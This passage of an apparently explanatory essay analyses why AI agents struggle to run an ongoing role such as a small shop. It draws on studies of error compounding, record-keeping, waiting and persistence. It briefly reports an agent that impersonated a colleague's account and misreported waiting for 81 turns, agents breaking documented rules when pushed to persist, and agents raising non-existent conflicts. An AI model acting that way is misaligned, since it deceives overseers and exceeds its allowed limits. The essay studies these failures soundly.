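| Shop agent | Fixable faults open at a time | Lasting faults per year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.36 | 7.3 |
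| 99% success per task | 0.18 | 3.7 |
| 95% of faults fixed | 0.38 | 3.7 |
| Fixing takes two weeks | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Only half of faults fixed | 0.20 | 37 |

Raising the share of faults fixed from 90% to 95% reduces lasting faults as much as halving the agent's error rate. For an agent that is already fairly reliable, better bookkeeping checks may help as much as a better model. Slow discovery can also let problems affect each other. If they take two weeks to surface, as with the unpaid supplier and the empty shelf, the shop usually has two or three open at once.

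The chain model still applies to mistakes that end the role. Suppose that one fault in 200 ruins the business, for instance by emptying the bank account, which works out to one task in 10,000. The agent's chance of getting through a year of 3,650 tasks is then 0.9999^3650, or about 69%, and its chance of lasting nine years is about 4%. The shop therefore does have a half-life, of a little under two years, but it depends on the rate of ruinous mistakes rather than the rate of all mistakes. An owner could lengthen it by limiting how much money the agent can spend without approval, even if the agent itself doesn't improve.

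Li and colleagues do a similar calculation for a chain of 100 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are right may be as low as 0.6%. If a check after every 13 steps corrects 99% of faulty states, the risk that any check leaves a fault behind is below 4%. With a single check at the end, the risk is below 1%, because only one check can fail. But running a shop has no final step, and a check at the end of the month would come after the agent had sent its orders and payments. Li and colleagues recommend checking before any irreversible action.

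They also show that a checker who reads only the agent's own records can't catch every fault. If the agent has marked an unpaid invoice as paid, a second agent reading the same ledger will see it listed as paid, but could catch the mistake by checking the bank statement.

The 90% in the shop example is invented, and real agents may do much worse. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. A language model did the annotation, and because the study looked only at failures, it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes. Still, the results suggest that noticing a problem and fixing it are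 separate abilities.

Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again. For example, a shop agent that has misunderstood the owner's refund rules will give the same wrong refunds after a restart.

### Dividing a role into tickets

Many workplaces already organize work into tickets, which are short written requests that somebody closes when the work is done. Ordinary software could open a ticket whenever stock falls below a set level, an invoice arrives or a customer writes. A scheduler could then give each ticket and the relevant records to a fresh agent. If this worked, agents good at half-hour tasks could run a business for years, and nobody would need an agent with a month-long horizon.

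Tickets would also help with repair, because each has a success signal that lets a second agent or a person check the result before it affects anything else. They fit METR's rule that independent pieces of work count as separate tasks. Ngo's claim that projects longer than a year almost always break up into smaller ones also supports using tickets.

Taken to its limit, however, the argument implies that a system able to do every one-second task could automate the whole economy, since any larger task can in principle be split into seconds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls this idea absurd. Each tiny piece would depend on a great deal of context, and it would be hard to tell which piece had caused a good or bad result.

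A more realistic version involves what Ngo would call a ten-minute AGI. When METR first published its chart, the best systems had horizons of about an hour, yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take much less than an hour. Two of Epoch AI's three explanations are that horizons vary enormously between kinds of work and that the systems are not reliable enough. A similar analysis based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. As for reliability, a system with a one-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of less than a minute at 99%, both on METR's curve and in Ord's half-life model.

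The third explanation, that real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate, matters most for roles. The essay's author went through some of his emails and asked why an AI system hadn't answered them. To reply to a message about a job, it would have needed to know whether he was interested and when he was free, and to follow up on a project, what he and the sender had said in an earlier conversation. Giving the system access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyday conversations raises privacy and security problems.

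A customer emails the shop to ask whether a late candle order will still arrive in time for a birthday. The manager can reply in two minutes because they know that this supplier is usually three days late, that the customer had a damaged parcel last month, and that the owner would rather pay for a courier than lose a regular customer. A fresh agent with only a ticket and the customer's message has none of this information. The ticket can include it only if somebody has written it down and recognised that it was relevant.

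Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes a related objection to reading METR's results as a forecast for whole jobs. Few if any of METR's tasks involve working with a colleague or negotiating with a vendor. METR itself says most jobs are not made up of well-specified tasks.

Labour economists commonly describe a job as a bundle of tasks. An employer gives the whole bundle to one person when dividing it would cost more than it saved, perhaps because handovers take time or because one task produces knowledge that another needs. In a shop, for example, the person who fills the shelves is the first to notice that nobody is buying the blue candles, which is useful to know when placing orders. One machine that filled shelves perfectly and another that placed orders perfectly wouldn't necessarily replace that person.

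This argument may be weaker for AI agents than for people. Agents can copy their full notes to each other with almost no effort, so a handover between them could take much less effort than one between two employees. But copying only passes on knowledge that is in the notes, and an agent filling shelves would have to decide that the blue candles were worth including.

Somebody also has to choose the tasks and fit the results together, and the formula *p*^*n* covers only the tasks on the list. If the shop needs ten tasks a day and one in 50 never becomes a ticket, that adds 0.2 faults a day. This roughly doubles the total, even though the agents still succeed on 98% of their tickets. Missed tasks are also harder to repair, because they leave no result for a checker to look at. If a supplier raises its minimum order and nobody opens a ticket about it, the owner may not find out until the candles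 don't arrive.

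## How errors and records carry over between tasks

The chain model leaves out the state that carries over from one task to the next. Once the shop agent has marked an unpaid invoice as paid, it bases later decisions about cash and orders on a false figure.

When errors carry over between tasks, one mistake can lead to more, but the chance of a faultless month stays the same. That chance depends only on how often the agent succeeds when every earlier task has gone right. Suppose the shop agent fails 2% of its 300 monthly tasks, but fails 4% once the records contain a mistake that nobody has fixed. Its chance of a faultless month is still 0.2%, but the expected number of mistakes rises from six to 11.

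### False records

An agent can spend a long time acting on a false assumption. In a study of how agents' mistakes spread, Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In the study's 95 failed runs, the first fault typically came less than a fifth of the way through, and the failure became visible about two-thirds of a run later.

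Software is a convenient place to measure how errors carry over, because automatic tests can show when a mistake enters and how long it stays. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation and worked on the code left from the previous one. Hidden tests then checked everything requested so far, but the agent never saw the results.

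The ten models completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time. At that rate, the chain model predicts that 36% of the chains (0.95^20) would contain no mistakes. The actual share was slightly higher, at 39%. Another 12% contained a mistake but passed every test by the end, which brought the total to 51%.

The difference appeared after the first mistake. The table shows the success rate on the next request by the number of earlier requests still failing their tests.

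| Model | None failing | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |

Some of this decline occurs because hard requests tend to occur together. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16% of the chains, and none failed on another 16%. But agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when Cuadron and Gupta reran requests that had followed a mistake, starting instead from the developers' own code.

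Better models made fewer mistakes, but a mistake in the code still made them much more likely to fail the next request. The agents eventually repaired only 14 to 33% of the failed tests, far below the 90% repair rate assumed for the shop. They most often failed by breaking something outside the request, which is hard to notice when the request itself seems finished.

A test called AccountingBench suggests that financial records can go wrong in the same way. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the research company Penrose gave agents a year of financial data from a real software company and had them close the books month after month. After the first month, the best models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Later, the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The agents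 sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, and then struggled to correct the entries. Once the books contained errors, the agents became confused and stopped trying to fix them.

The errors seem to accumulate faster than independent errors would. Twelve separate monthly errors of 1% would total 12% if they all went in the same direction, and about 3.5% if their directions were random. But the later months may also have been harder. Testing this would require giving an agent correct books for, say, the ninth month and comparing the results, as Cuadron and Gupta did with code.

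AccountingBench tested models from 2025, and a newer accounting benchmark doesn't show whether later models still have the problem. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether agents can reconcile conflicting files and carry their conclusions through a monthly close. The best agent scored 71.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. But each of the test's ten simulated businesses is frozen at the end of one month, so mistakes can't carry over into the next.

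### Quick fixes

An agent can also do a task correctly in a way that makes later tasks harder. A shop agent might file every puzzling expense under "miscellaneous", which balances the books today but leaves somebody to sort the expenses out for the tax return. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that such shortcuts create later.

Coding agents might run up this debt quickly. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. It notes that code can become wordier and lose its structure without failing any test, and that these problems show only as an agent's own work accumulates. It also reports that pass rates fell from 80% to 38% in SWE-Milestone, which chains 98 development milestones. In the chain model, an agent's success rate at each milestone shouldn't depend on whose code it builds on. But the inherited code may have been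 untidy or contained mistakes, and a falling pass rate can't show which.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the agent itself had left after earlier tasks. They used 100 sequences of three tasks, five coding systems and two models, which produced 1,996 pairs of runs on later tasks.

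Agents completed later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than in the comparison run. The gap averaged 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, agents in the own-code run succeeded only 1.8 points more often.

The next table uses a stricter standard, which also requires the tests from all earlier tasks to pass.

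| Later tasks | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the inherited code worked, the agents showed no extra decline. Pan and colleagues also removed the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved or that the researchers couldn't check. On the remaining tasks, the agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

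The 1.9% in the middle row partly reflects the scoring, which required the agent to repair old failures that nobody had told it about. But even on the new task alone, agents in this group scored 7.6 points lower when they started from their own code than from the developers' code. In one sequence, an agent wrote faulty logic for splitting text into lines, reused it in the next task and failed, although it solved the same task from the developers' code. Missing work also caused failures. In 28% of the cases where the code already failed earlier tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

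Cuadron and Gupta found something similar in their longer chains. When every earlier request had passed its tests, agents scored an average of one point lower on their own code than on human-written code, though three models scored three to four points lower.

In both studies, undetected mistakes hurt later work much more than untidy code did. However, the sequences may have been too short for shortcuts to matter. A "miscellaneous" account, for example, does little harm in its first week but may do a lot by the end of the year. Pan and colleagues' sequences had only three tasks each, and the tasks were small, with a median of 17 changed lines in the developers' version.

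### Instructions lost in a summary

When a model's context window fills up, many scaffolds replace the older text with a summary, which engineers call compaction. If the owner wrote "stop buying from that supplier" in March and the summary leaves it out, the agent may order from that supplier in April without any sign that something is missing. Nijkamp and colleagues, citing two other studies from 2026, write that compaction silently erases such constraints.

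Nijkamp and colleagues' own ten-day research agent avoided the problem by saving everything important in files outside the context window. One file held the person's past answers as standing decisions, and the agent reread it at the start of every session and after every compaction. The agent also cited the source file for every number in its summaries, so a later session could look it up. They report that the agent kept track of its work through all of its context resets. This shows that good records can preserve instructions, but without a comparison run that lacked the files, we can't tell how much they helped.

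A written instruction wasn't always enough, either. One of the helper agents stopped watching a job before it finished, which left an expensive computer idle. Every helper's instructions were then given a rule against this, but it happened again. The problem stopped only when the scaffold blocked helpers from quitting while their jobs were running. A shop owner could similarly set the ordering software to refuse the banned supplier, which would work even if the agent forgot the ban.

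Longer tasks give an agent more chances to forget something. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON to study how failures change with task length. They define length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so a short task still counts as short even if an agent takes 50 actions on it. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

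The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. They added depth by putting more necessary steps within one task, such as another permission check before changing a file. They added breadth by combining several independent tasks, so that the agent had to keep track of them all and keep them from interfering with each other. In the shop, depth would be an invoice that needs more checks, and breadth would be handling invoices, emails and orders in the same session.

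HORIZON covers more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks got longer, the main problems became planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint the agent had been following. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

In at least one kind of task, success fell much faster than the chain model predicts. The researchers describe robot agents that reliably make a single move, such as placing a coloured cube, but fail completely when a task needs three moves in a row. If each move succeeded 95% of the time, the chain model would predict 86% success on all three. But added steps can be harder in themselves, so a steep decline as depth increases doesn't prove that earlier steps interfered with later ones. Testing breadth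 by joining separate tasks is fairer, because the success rate for the joined tasks should equal the product of their separate rates unless combining them causes trouble.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't be enough and that agents need better planning, memory and control. They base this on the mix of failures and didn't test whether better memory would close the gap.

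### Models that see their own mistakes

Even with correct records and complete instructions, an agent may do worse because its earlier mistakes are still in its context window. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task that needed no planning. They gave a model a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

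Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Under the chain model, a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would bring that chance down to 50% only after about 69 turns (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69). Qwen3-32B's accuracy per turn therefore fell as the task went on.

One possible reason is that models do worse as the text in front of them gets longer. Another, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, is that a model tends to continue whatever pattern it sees, including a pattern of wrong answers. To tell the two apart, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. The conversation stayed the same length, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

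Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns, but they still got worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues also found this effect of past errors, called self-conditioning, in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop online.

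The growing length of the conversation is a more likely cause of Qwen3-32B's early first mistakes than self-conditioning, which can't affect a model until it has made a mistake. Self-conditioning explains why mistakes multiply after the first one, as in the shop example with 11 mistakes instead of six.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not have this problem. On turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training these models to get correct results makes them less likely to continue a pattern. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers.

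Removing the history helped models without reasoning too, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly. When keeping a running total, a model can ignore its old answers and recalculate from the original numbers. A shop agent can do the same with its cash balance if it has the bank statements, but the statements don't show what it promised a customer last week. It has to rely on its notes for that, so a reasoning model could still inherit a false record even if it no longer copies its earlier mistakes.

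In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of coding requests, each request began in a new conversation, so the agent encountered earlier mistakes in the code rather than in a dialogue containing its previous answers. Recent models were still much more likely to fail.

### Catching mistakes from outside

Restarting an agent on the same faulty code without telling it about the fault didn't help, and neither did three other scaffolds. Asking another agent to review the work helped little. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge 2,180 finished changes, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models were too lenient and accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong changes. The other three were stricter, but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct changes. In a survey of the field, Chen and colleagues similarly report that models don't reliably improve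 their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information.

After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. After an agent repaired a mistake, its next request was no more likely to fail than if it had never made the mistake.

More than half of the mistakes remained after the repair attempt, however. The attempts also broke things that had worked, and the share of chains in which a passing test later failed rose by three to nine percentage points. Repeating a message that said only that something was wrong soon stopped helping much. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of that message.

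False alarms did little harm. When the researchers wrongly rejected one correct change in ten, completion fell by at most two points, because the agents almost never broke code that already worked. A shop owner may therefore not need to be sure that an odd-looking entry in the books is wrong before querying it.

Cuadron and Gupta's agents received the message before they started the next request, and the researchers advise users to check each piece of work before building on it. That timing is harder to get right in a shop, where an unpaid supplier may not complain until the agent has already spent the money.

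## How agents find work, wait and keep going

Checking an agent's work can catch a wrong order but not an order the agent never thought to place. A shop manager has to notice, without being told, that candles are running low, decide whether restocking them matters more than a refund request, wait for the supplier's reply and carry on the next morning. An agent could be good at some of these and bad at others.

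A score on bounded tasks is little evidence of how well an agent finds work, waits or keeps going. The prompt supplies the goal, so the agent doesn't have to notice what needs doing or weigh it against other duties. Usually nothing changes unless the agent acts, so it has no reason to wait. The run ends when the agent submits its result, so it never has to carry on afterwards. Two agents with the same time horizon could therefore behave very differently in an ongoing role.

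### Noticing that something needs doing

In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find an office worker's tasks as well as do them. They simulated six months at a company and showed the agent one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files as they stood on a particular day. The records of 44 employees contained 120 tasks, mixed in with requests that someone had already answered, requests to colleagues and background material. The agent listed the tasks the employee still had to do, then carried out each correctly listed task in a fresh session. The overall score counts a missed task as zero.

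| Model | Tasks missed, of 120 | Listed finished requests treated as open | Score on tasks found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 19% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 9% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 13% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 100% | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Finding tasks didn't guarantee completing them. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly all of them, but it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked on 41% of those it found, and it came seventh of 17 models overall. Grok 4.7 also found most of the tasks, but it usually treated finished requests as still open. This didn't lower its overall score, because the test carried out only the tasks the employee really owed. In a shop, an agent that made the same mistake could pay an invoice twice.

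The strongest models seem good at noticing tasks here, but the scaffold included an instruction to search for them, and every task came from a request somewhere in the records. It is harder to notice a change that nobody has mentioned. *VibeLifeBench* (Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, 2026) tests this with 200 simulated assignments, such as organising a family trip or following a rental dispute, that typically last about a month. Most events wake the agent with a message or a reminder, but 1,483 of the 7,453 are silent. For example, a flight's status changes to "delayed", and the agent finds out only if it checks the booking again when something else wakes it.

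The best of seven models earned 32.5 points out of 100. The score also covers budgets, unstated constraints and safety, so it doesn't show how many points the agents lost by missing unannounced changes. Still, the test is closer to the shop, where a supplier may raise its minimum order on its website without writing to anyone.

### Choosing among duties

Once an agent has noticed several things that need doing, it has to decide which to do first. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents ten scenarios that each last seven to ten simulated days. One of its scores measures whether the agent does urgent work first and puts off competing work when time or computing power is short. Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7%, and the other eight models scored below 20%.

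This score correlated only weakly (0.31) with how well the agents identified useful work and carried it out. The main experiments switched off the models' reasoning, so agents in ordinary use may choose better. The scaffold also greatly affected Opus 5's score.

Good timing can matter more to users than a perfect result. Oh and colleagues asked 30 people to judge written scenarios. The participants accepted correct help only 27% of the time when it competed with work already under way, but they accepted help the agent had prepared during off hours 98% of the time, even if it needed correcting. Reconciling invoices is useful, but an agent that does it on a busy Saturday while customers wait for replies has chosen a bad time.

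Agents can also see conflicts that don't exist. In the simulated company, two requests on the same day often concerned the same customer account. Many agents read them as contradictory rules and asked which to follow, although they could have carried out both. In business software, 29% of task attempts ended with the agent asking a question or reporting that it was blocked. Nobody answered, because each attempt was a single session. A real shop owner could have replied in a minute, so the test may understate how useful a cautious agent would be. However, an owner who has to answer such questions all day is still doing part of the agent's job.

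### Waiting without missing the event

In practice, agents spend much of their time waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of coding agents in real use. In the median session, the model and its tools ran for only 20% of the time. The agent spent the rest waiting, for example for a person's approval or another agent's result. Benchmarks leave out this waiting because each step starts as soon as the previous one ends.

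An agent waiting for an event has to decide how often to check for it. If it checks every *d* hours during a wait of *T* hours, it makes *T*/*d* checks and learns of the event *d*/2 hours late on average. Halving the delay doubles the number of checks. A shop agent watching a supplier's website for 30 days would make 720 checks if it checked hourly, with an average delay of half an hour, or 30 checks if it checked daily, with an average delay of 12 hours.

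*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off using 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including email, a calendar and share trading, each of which plays back a ten-minute script of events. In 38 tasks, the agent only has to watch for something and report it, such as a share price reaching $520. In 42, it also has to act, for example by opening conversations to look for a file. In the other 20, the event never happens and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end, so an agent that simply announces success after a while fails.

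The researchers gave agents one of two tools. The first, *sleep*, pauses the agent for a number of seconds it chooses. The second, *wait_for*, takes a description of the event the agent is waiting for. Ordinary software compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second. When something new appears, and only then, it prompts the model to judge whether the event has happened. The table shows results for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested, including a version with the script stretched to 40 minutes.

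| | *sleep*, 10 min | *wait_for*, 10 min | *sleep*, 40 min | *wait_for*, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 s | 52 s | 39 s | 55 s |

With *sleep*, agents paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. GPT-5.4 reacted a little sooner this way, but at five to ten times the cost. It also failed more often, mainly because it gave up. It sometimes stopped watching and reported that the event hadn't happened yet, which was true but not what the user had asked for. When no event was coming, it kept watching to the end in 14 of 20 tasks with *sleep* and 19 of 20 with *wait_for*.

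On tasks that required action, however, *sleep* did better, with 60% success against 50% for *wait_for*. This may be because *wait_for* monitors the open page, and a file inside an unopened conversation doesn't change that page.

These results probably understate what newer models can do, but the test is also easier than running a shop. Forty minutes is a short wait, and the prompt specifies what to watch for. Most of the events also leave a lasting trace, so an agent that checks late can still succeed, whereas an agent running a shop would miss a supplier's one-day discount if it checked after the offer ended.

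An agent can score well overall and still be unable to wait. Maldaner and colleagues cite results from Gaia2, a benchmark that uses simulated phone apps, where GPT-5 completed 42.1% of all tasks but none of those that depended on timing. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the timed tasks, completing 8.5% of them.

### Continuing when nothing forces it

Agents could also fail to keep working. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and instructed agents to work on each for a full stated period, between one minute and 60 hours. Each agent attempted every task three times, with the longest requested period typically 16 times the shortest. A timer outside the agent's reach recorded how long each attempt took.

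The researchers also asked the agents to predict how long each task would take them if they were given no instruction about time. For 23 finished tasks, the researchers asked them to estimate how long the work had taken. In one version of this second test, the record had no timestamps or other clues about time.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
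| Stopped early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ran late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical error in following the request | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Increase in running time for a request 16 times longer | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |
| Typical error in forecasting | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Typical error in looking back without time clues | about 2.6× | 5.4× | about 2.6× |

An error of 2× means the agent was off by a factor of two in either direction. The differences in how agents followed requests come mostly from the models, since those differences remained when the researchers swapped the scaffolds of Fable and Astra.

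An agent can run for the requested time without working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 runs in which Astra finished on time on tasks that involved tools. Near the end of 11 runs, Astra was still improving the result or waiting for a job it needed. In another 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

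Fable's early stops were often reasonable, because more time seldom helped. On nearly two-thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as for the shortest. Fable did work longer when asked to on open-ended tasks, such as optimising a program. The fitted trend implies that, given 16 times as long, it worked about eight times longer on these tasks, compared with about 1.6 times on the other benchmarks. An agent eventually runs out of useful things to do on a bounded task, so stopping early on one is weak evidence that it would neglect a shop.

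In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 a body on a simulated island for 30 hours. They told the agents to be curious but set them no task. The agents built towers, tested the island's physics and invented sports. One spent the last 15 hours laying out a new pattern on the ground every hour.

So agents can at least invent activities for themselves. But the scaffold started a new session every hour and prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. These prompts kept the program running but couldn't guarantee that the agent would act, and sometimes an agent replied with a single full stop and did nothing. This is a worry for an agent running a shop too, since some agents in year-long business simulations gradually stopped acting.

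An agent pushed to keep going may break rules to finish its task. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models jobs that they couldn't complete without breaking a documented rule, and found that making the agents more persistent raised the rate of violations from 29% to 58%. For example, a shop agent told to fill every order might buy from a supplier its owner has banned.

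### What a scheduler can and cannot decide

Much of an agent's ability to find work, wait and keep going arguably doesn't have to come from the model. People also rely on calendars, alarms and reminders from colleagues, and we don't conclude that they can't hold a job. If an agent consists of a model and its scaffold, then an alarm in the scaffold is part of the agent.

Developers already build agents with a "heartbeat", which *CONTRA* (2026) describes as a device that wakes the agent at regular intervals to work through a short checklist, such as looking for urgent emails or events in the next two days. Other scaffolds give the agent some control over when it is prompted. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a tool that lets the model choose how many seconds to wait before it resumes. In *CORAL* (2026), agents can change how often a supervising program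 interrupts them and the instructions it gives them.

This reply is convincing for waiting and continuing. A scheduler keeps running through a quiet week, and the *wait_for* tool made GPT-5.4 cheaper to run and better at waiting without any change to the model. A clock also solves most of the problem of telling the time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko left the timestamps in the record, Sol's typical error in estimating elapsed time afterwards was only 7%. A shop agent with a dated log is therefore unlikely to mistake an hour for a week and chase a supplier too soon.

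The reply is weaker for noticing and choosing. A scheduler can decide when to wake the agent, and simple software can watch for any event that somebody has described in advance, but neither can work out which events are worth watching for. If the heartbeat's checklist is empty, the agent does nothing, even when things are going wrong in the shop. If the only item is to read the email every morning, the agent will still miss a higher minimum order that appears only on the supplier's website. A fixed schedule also brings back the trade-off between cost and delay, because events can happen between checks.

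The agent could write the checklist itself, but it would still have to notice what belongs on it and keep it up to date. Suppose an alarm goes off when ten boxes of candles are left, which is plenty when the shop sells one a day and the supplier delivers within a week. In December the shop sells three a day, so ten boxes last just over three days. The alarm still goes off at ten boxes, but the shelf can be empty for about half the week unless somebody has looked at the sales and raised the threshold.

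## Why agents do worse when tasks are messy or success is unclear

Raising the candle threshold in December takes judgment. Nobody tells the agent the right number, and it may take weeks to find out that the agent chose the wrong one. METR's original tasks are cleaner, because each comes with instructions and a program scores the result. METR noticed that agents did worse on tasks unlike these, and in 2025 it tried to measure how much worse.

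### Counting the ways a task is messy

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder for agents than benchmark tasks. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and the number present is the task's messiness score. The last column of the table informally applies the same list to running a shop.

| Feature | Meaning | Running a shop |
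|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified | Yes |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something the agent can't easily replace | Yes |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily return to the starting state | Yes |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker practitioner could well do lasting damage early on | Yes |
| Changing environment | Things change even if the agent does nothing | Yes |
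| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent caused an effect | Yes |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A person has some part in the marking | Yes |
| Implicit purpose | A result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the marking allows for this | Yes |
| Unstated scoring | The agent can't be sure how to trade one aim against another | Yes |
| Exploited weakness | An opponent takes advantage of poor decisions | Sometimes |
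| No means of checking | The agent can't check its answer without real effort | Yes |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must work with others or run several processes at once | Sometimes |
| Self-modification | The agent must change itself or build itself a tool | No |
| Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at many kinds of task | No |
| Information seeking | The agent must find out things it couldn't know in advance | Yes |
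| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | Sometimes |

METR gives examples of some of these. For difficult counterfactuals, Kwa and colleagues imagine an agent speeding up a computer network that occasionally slows down by itself. After a slowdown, the agent can't easily tell whether its last change caused it. For implicit purpose, they imagine an agent training a small language model that meets every stated accuracy target but takes a minute to produce one token.

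METR's tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The shop scores at least 11 and perhaps 14, well above any task METR tested.

Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so simply comparing messy tasks with clean ones would mix up two causes of failure. To separate them, the researchers worked out how often agents should succeed at each task given its length, and subtracted this from how often they actually did. They then fitted a straight line to the differences:

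observed success − success predicted from length = constant − 0.081 × messiness score

Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. At that rate, agents that succeed at 60% of two-hour tasks with a messiness score of 3 would be expected to succeed at about 20% of those with a score of 8.

However, messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation left after accounting for task length (*R*² = 0.251). METR (2026) also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an agent's chance of completing it in SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs. This is puzzling because price should roughly follow the hours a person needs, and METR offers no explanation.

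The line can't be extended to the shop either. Raising the messiness score from 3.2 points to 11 would lower the predicted success rate by 63 percentage points, and raising it to 14 would lower it by 87, which would give many agents a success rate below zero. Predicting a success rate also requires a task length, and the role doesn't have one.

In METR's data, agents succeeded less often on messier tasks, but messiness did not slow their progress. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier half.

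These results come from older models, the strongest of which was o3. The researchers picked features that seemed to trouble the models of the time, and warned that this probably exaggerated the link between messiness and failure. They also warned that the adjustment would work less well for models released much later, so the eight-point penalty may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

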